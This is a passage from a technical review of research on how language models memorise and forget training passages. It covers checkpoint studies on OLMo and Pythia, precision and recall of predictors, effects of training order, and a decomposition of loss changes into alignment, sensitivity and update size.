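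The models memorised nouns, proper nouns and numbers faster than verbs and adjectives. They also learned which part of speech came next before they learned the exact word. Tirumala and colleagues suggest that names and numbers help to identify a particular text. In support of this, a model memorised faster when each training example began with a unique number. Enlarging the vocabulary to make room for these numbers sped up memorisation by itself, but adding them to the examples sped it up further.

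### Passages that come and go

*The Impact of Training Order on Memorization and Forgetting* (Leybzon, 2024) tested 112 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on the openings of about 1.2 million training documents. Each checkpoint received 32 tokens and had to produce the next 32 exactly. Together, the checkpoints reproduced 44,559 different passages, but the final model reproduced only 26,423. Testing only the final model would have missed 41% of the passages reproduced at some point.

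Most of the losses were temporary. The checkpoint three quarters of the way through training reproduced 4,722 passages that the previous one had failed on, but only 129 of these had never been reproduced by any earlier checkpoint. The next checkpoint failed on 4,538 passages, and later checkpoints reproduced all but 102 of them. The model probably kept most of the information about these passages throughout, since a single wrong token counts as a failure.

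Within the first 6% of training, the model had already reproduced half of the passages that it reproduced at the end, but it may not have learned all of them from their own documents by then. The earliest trained checkpoint, after less than 1% of training, reproduced 3,096 passages. If the documents came in random order, the model had trained on only about 11,000 of the 1.2 million by then, so it probably completed most of the 3,096 from templates, stock phrases or copies in other documents. The final model still reproduced 94% of them, as one would expect of text whose pattern keeps recurring.

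The types of text support this explanation. Licences and copyright notices made up 7.0% of the passages that the final model reproduced but only 1.4% of a random sample, while news made up 0.2% of the reproduced passages and 7.2% of the sample. Contact details were about three times as common among the reproduced passages as in the sample, and many of those that lasted through most of training followed a template. A language model assigned these categories, with some errors.

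### Predicting what a large model will memorise

If models memorise passages in a consistent order, a small or partly trained model should indicate what a large one will keep. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) tested this by trying to predict which passages the finished 12-billion-parameter Pythia model would reproduce. The test again was whether the model, given 32 tokens of a passage, produced the next 32.

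Precision is the share of the predictor's passages that the finished model also reproduced. Recall is the share of the finished model's passages that the predictor had already reproduced. The compute estimates below assume that training compute is proportional to model size times the amount of text.

| Predictor | Share of full training cost | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished 70M model | 0.6% | 95.6% | 19.7% |
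| Finished 1.4B model | 12% | 92.6% | 55.4% |
| 12B model after 16% of training | 16% | 91.8% | 50.0% |
| Finished 6.9B model | 58% | 88.4% | 79.5% |
| 12B model after 58% of training | 58% | 91.1% | 71.1% |
| 12B model after 86% of training | 86% | 94.3% | 91.6% |

High precision means that the large model memorised nearly every passage the small ones did, along with others. This is expected if the same passages are most likely to be memorised at every model size, and larger models also memorise less likely ones. But a developer who wants to keep private text out of a model needs high recall, and every low-compute predictor missed about half or more of the passages the large model memorised. The fully trained smaller model did better than the partly trained large one at 58% of the compute.

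The tests of partly trained models used only passages from the first 16% of training, so every checkpoint had already trained on all of them. Yet the earliest checkpoint failed to reproduce half of the passages that the finished model reproduced. The model must have learned to reproduce these later, perhaps because it trained on more copies or became better at predicting text in general. The finished model failed to reproduce about 8% of the passages that the early checkpoint could.

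### Whether the order of training matters

Biderman and colleagues suggested placing sensitive text early in training, so that developers could use checkpoints to detect whether the model was memorising it before training ended. The idea relied on a finding in *Pythia* (2023) that training order had little effect on memorisation. The number of memorised passages per batch closely followed a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that occur at a constant rate. If late text were much easier to memorise, the rate would have risen during training.

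*Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that later studies with more refined methods found that models do memorise late text more readily. The timed insertions in *Hubble* support this finding. In *Studying Memorization Dynamics in Large Language Models Across Pre-Training*, text from the final phase of training a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model was more extractable than earlier text, even though the model had seen it fewer times. Developers often choose different kinds of text for this phase, which may account for part of the difference.

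Recency and repetition are not enough to predict which passages a model keeps. The *Position* paper also cites evidence that models memorise new passages most readily 10% to 20% of the way through training. Before that, a model has more free capacity but may not have learned enough about language to encode a whole passage. The paper still lists as an open problem how to predict which sequences a large model will memorise.

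### Splitting a change in loss into three factors

A loss curve shows when a model learns or loses a passage, but it doesn't explain why. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, divide each update into parts: one for every sequence in the batch, one for gradients carried over from earlier batches, and one for weight decay. Each part changes the loss on a passage *x* by

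change in loss = −(sensitivity × update size × alignment) = −‖Φ(*x*)‖ × ‖*u*‖ × cos(Φ(*x*), *u*)

Here *u* is the vector that this part subtracts from the parameters, and its length ‖*u*‖ is the update size. Φ(*x*) is the gradient of the loss on the passage, averaged along the straight line from the old parameters to the new ones. Its length is the sensitivity, or how strongly the loss changes when the parameters move. Alignment is the cosine similarity of *u* and Φ(*x*). It is positive if the update lowers the loss, negative if it raises the loss, and zero if it leaves the loss unchanged. Averaging the gradient makes the formula exact, so the contributions of all the parts add up to the total change.

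Suppose the loss on the boathouse notice has a sensitivity of 2, and each update has a size of 0.01. An update from the notice itself with an alignment of 0.3 lowers the loss by 0.006. An update from other text with an alignment of −0.1 raises it by 0.002, so three such updates cancel the reduction.

Eichin and colleagues applied the formula to six Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they drew 32 passages in each of four groups, leaving out code and repetitive text. The memorised groups follow Prashanth and colleagues' distinction between recitation and recollection. The values are averages for the 1-billion-parameter model over most of training.

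| Group | Exact copies | Alignment with the passage's own update | Alignment with updates from other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised, repeated (recitation) | More than 5 | 0.3 to 0.4 | Negative |
| Memorised, rare (recollection) | Up to 5 | About 0.25 | Near zero |
| Not memorised, repeated | More than 5 | About 0.18 | Near zero |
| Not memorised, rare | Up to 5 | About 0.18 | Near zero |

Training ran for 143,000 updates. The loss on repeated memorised passages separated from the loss on the unmemorised groups after only 256 updates, and the loss on rare memorised passages did so after 1,000. By update 10,000, the model's top guess was right for more than 80% of the tokens in memorised passages, nearly twice the share in unmemorised ones. Its score on a test of basic grammar levelled off at about the same time. Eichin and colleagues conclude that much of memorisation happens early,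 while the model is learning general language skills.

For rare passages, however, the first separation comes too early to result from memorising the passages themselves. The deduplicated collection has 207 billion tokens, according to Lesci and Meister, and the first 1,000 updates cover about 2 billion of them, so a passage with five copies had only about a 5% chance of appearing by then. The rare memorised passages must have been easier to predict from the start, or have had near-duplicates that the count of exact copies missed.

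### Renewal and isolation

Eichin and colleagues attribute the alignment values to two ways in which passages become memorised. Updates from other text and weight decay both weaken the model's memory of repeated passages, so these stay memorised only because the model keeps seeing further copies. The model stores rare memorised passages in directions that other updates hardly change, so it retains them without seeing them again. It also learns more from each exposure to either kind of passage than from each exposure to an unmemorised one. In larger models, other text and weight decay do less damage, which would explain why these models forget less. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues also found less interference in larger models.

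The account fits the measurements, but the negative alignment of repeated passages could be a result of repetition rather than the reason they need to be repeated. When a passage keeps appearing and its loss stays level, training on that passage lowers its loss, so other influences must be raising it by the same amount. The repeated passages that the model failed to memorise did not show this negative alignment, but they may have had far fewer copies.

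Isolation cannot be the whole explanation for the rare passages, because unmemorised passages also had an alignment near zero with other text. The memorised ones differed in responding more strongly to their own updates. None of the four groups consists of passages that the model stored and then lost. Comparing such passages with the rare ones that survived would directly test whether isolation protects memorised passages from being lost.

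The measurements help predict memorisation. At update 10,000, a simple classifier that used only the loss correctly sorted 84.4% of the 128 passages into memorised and unmemorised. Adding the alignments, sensitivity and update size raised this to 90.6%, or eight more passages. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 77.3% to 88.3%. However, half of the sample was memorised, far more than in real training text. If only one passage in 100 were memorised, a classifier that was right 90% of the time in both groups would wrongly flag about eleven passages for every one it flagged correctly.

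Eichin and colleagues also set small numbers of parameters to zero, choosing those that had contributed most to lowering the loss on the memorised passages. In the 1-billion-parameter model, zeroing about 0.002% of the parameters outside the embeddings stopped it from reproducing any of these passages, with little effect on its loss on other text. Removing a single attention head in the first layer had nearly the same effect on the passages, but not in models with 1.4 billion parameters or more. The parameters were evidently necessary for producing the passages, but they may help retrieve the text rather than store it. In the random-sequence experiments, for instance, attention layers identified a sequence and MLPs stored how it continued.

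All the alignment values come from simulated updates rather than from tracing each passage's actual appearances in training. At every checkpoint they tested, Eichin and colleagues added the passages to a batch from the end of the training data and calculated one update. The public checkpoints also lack the optimiser's records, which the training program uses to carry gradients forward and rescale them. The researchers left out the carried-over gradients, which had nine tenths of the weight in each real update, and estimated the rescaling from 256 other sequences.

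The rescaling matters most for a passage's alignment with its own update. Without rescaling, the update would point almost exactly along the passage's gradient, and the alignment would be close to 1 for every passage. The differences between 0.18 and 0.4 therefore depend on Adam's rescaling, which makes them depend on the quality of the estimate. The researchers expect the estimate to change the updates by only about 4% to 10%, less than the normal fluctuations in the real records.

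The sample is also small, and 10% to 20% of the supposedly memorised passages failed the exact test when the researchers repeated it. Usually only a few tokens differed, probably because of small numerical differences between computers.

### Whether larger models memorise faster

Eichin and colleagues agree with Tirumala and colleagues that larger models forget less, but say their results contradict the claim that larger models memorise faster. The two studies measured different things, which could explain the disagreement. Tirumala and colleagues measured accuracy on all the training text as models went through the same small collection many times. Eichin and colleagues followed a few passages that each model could reproduce at the end of training, which went through the data only about one and a half times.

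They also drew a separate sample for each model. Larger models memorise more passages, including some that smaller models never learn, so their samples probably contained harder text. A larger model could then seem slower even if it learned any given passage sooner.

The disagreement may also reflect a real difference in learning. Panwar, Weiss and colleagues (2025) found in *For Better or for Worse, Transformers Seek Patterns for Memorization* that larger models can memorise later than smaller ones when the data have weak patterns or none, an effect they call overthinking. But larger networks memorised faster in the experiments with random Zipfian sequences, so a lack of patterns does not always slow them down. Following the same passages through models of every size would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of passages.
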